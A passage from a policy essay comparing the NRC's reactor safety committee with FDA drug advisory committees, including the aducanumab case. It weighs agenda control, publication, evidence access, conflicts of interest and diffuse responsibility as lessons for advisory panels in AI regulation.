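Because the committee's opinion was public, doctors and insurers could act on it even though the regulator had rejected it. Some large hospitals refused to give patients the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited payment mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

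### What gives advice weight

These histories suggest five features that make advice hard to ignore. The table shows how far each committee has them.

| | Reactor committee before the 2025 order | Reactor committee under the November 2026 rule | FDA drug committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency consult it? | Yes, on new reactors, licence renewals and safety standards | Yes, on new reactors and safety standards | No, but the FDA must explain approving an entirely new drug without consulting |
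| Who sets the agenda? | Mostly the committee | The committee, within a shorter list of subjects | The FDA |
| What evidence do members see? | The applicant's and staff's technical documents, including confidential ones | The same | Mainly summaries by the company and the FDA |
| Does the public see the advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the agency reply? | Yes, to proposals for new rules | No | No, though it must record the reasons for its decision |

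Control of the agenda is probably the most underrated of the five. The FDA consulted its committee on aducanumab and published the answer, but this didn't help because the agency later based its decision on an issue it had not asked the committee about. A committee needs the right to add questions, and a regulator that changes the basis for its decision should have to consult the committee again.

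Publication is the easiest feature to adopt and may be the most powerful. Publishing the Fermi letter led to a law, and publishing the aducanumab vote gave Medicare a reason not to pay for the drug. But publication works best when someone other than the regulator can act, as Medicare could by refusing to pay. People living near the Fermi reactor could not refuse exposure to it. Where outsiders have no such choice, the regulator's duty to reply to the committee matters more, because the regulator must give a reason it is willing to defend in public, which a court or legislator can examine later.

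An expert panel's advice deserves weight only if the panel can see the relevant evidence. The EU's scientific panel on AI is weak in this respect because most of its members cannot read the confidential evidence behind an alert. The FRONTIER Act's panels on assessors' licences would need to see the assessors' reports as well as the plans in their applications.

### Delay, industry ties and diffuse responsibility

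Harshbarger's office argues that the reactor committee wastes limited time on settled matters, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which promotes advanced reactors, also wanted the NRC to reconsider its reviews. The complaint was partly justified when members worked through every chapter of an application after the staff had finished. Even so, people in the industry do not want to abolish the committee. The House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform* quotes the head of the industry's main trade group, who called the committee "a needed body", and a former NRC commissioner who found its second opinions very valuable.

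The committee can also save applicants money. Petti told the commissioners that a guideline written for older reactors might force a developer to build a million-dollar test facility to prove that liquid sodium removes heat, which nobody doubts. He had urged the staff to ask instead how large the safety margin was. The gains from shrinking the committee's role look small by comparison, since the NRC estimates that its November rule will save about $390,000 a year.

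Industry ties are a more serious objection. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied votes by almost 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. A typical member had about a 52% chance of voting for a company's product, compared with 63% for a member with financial ties only to that company. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

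An agency can keep many experienced people and exclude those who depend on the company under review. When advisers judge whether one company's drug works, any biases from their ties to rival companies may cancel out. This is less reassuring for AI, because such biases would not cancel out if every developer wanted the same lenient standard.

Disclosure before a meeting also doesn't cover payments made afterwards. In 2018 the journal *Science* examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs that it went on to approve. Forty later received more than $10,000 from the drugs' makers or their competitors. Companies hire leading specialists anyway, so the payments do not prove that anyone sold a vote, but a waiting period like the one in Ohio's AI bill would remove the suspicion.

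Finally, a committee can give officials someone to blame. A commissioner who approves a reactor can point to the experts' letter, and the experts can say that they only gave advice. The risk is greater if busy officials read a favourable letter instead of the evaluation. The law could reduce this risk by requiring one named official to sign the decision and answer each of the committee's main concerns in writing, even when the official agrees with its overall recommendation. For NuScale's reactor, that official would have had to state who would resolve the remaining boron problem, and by when.
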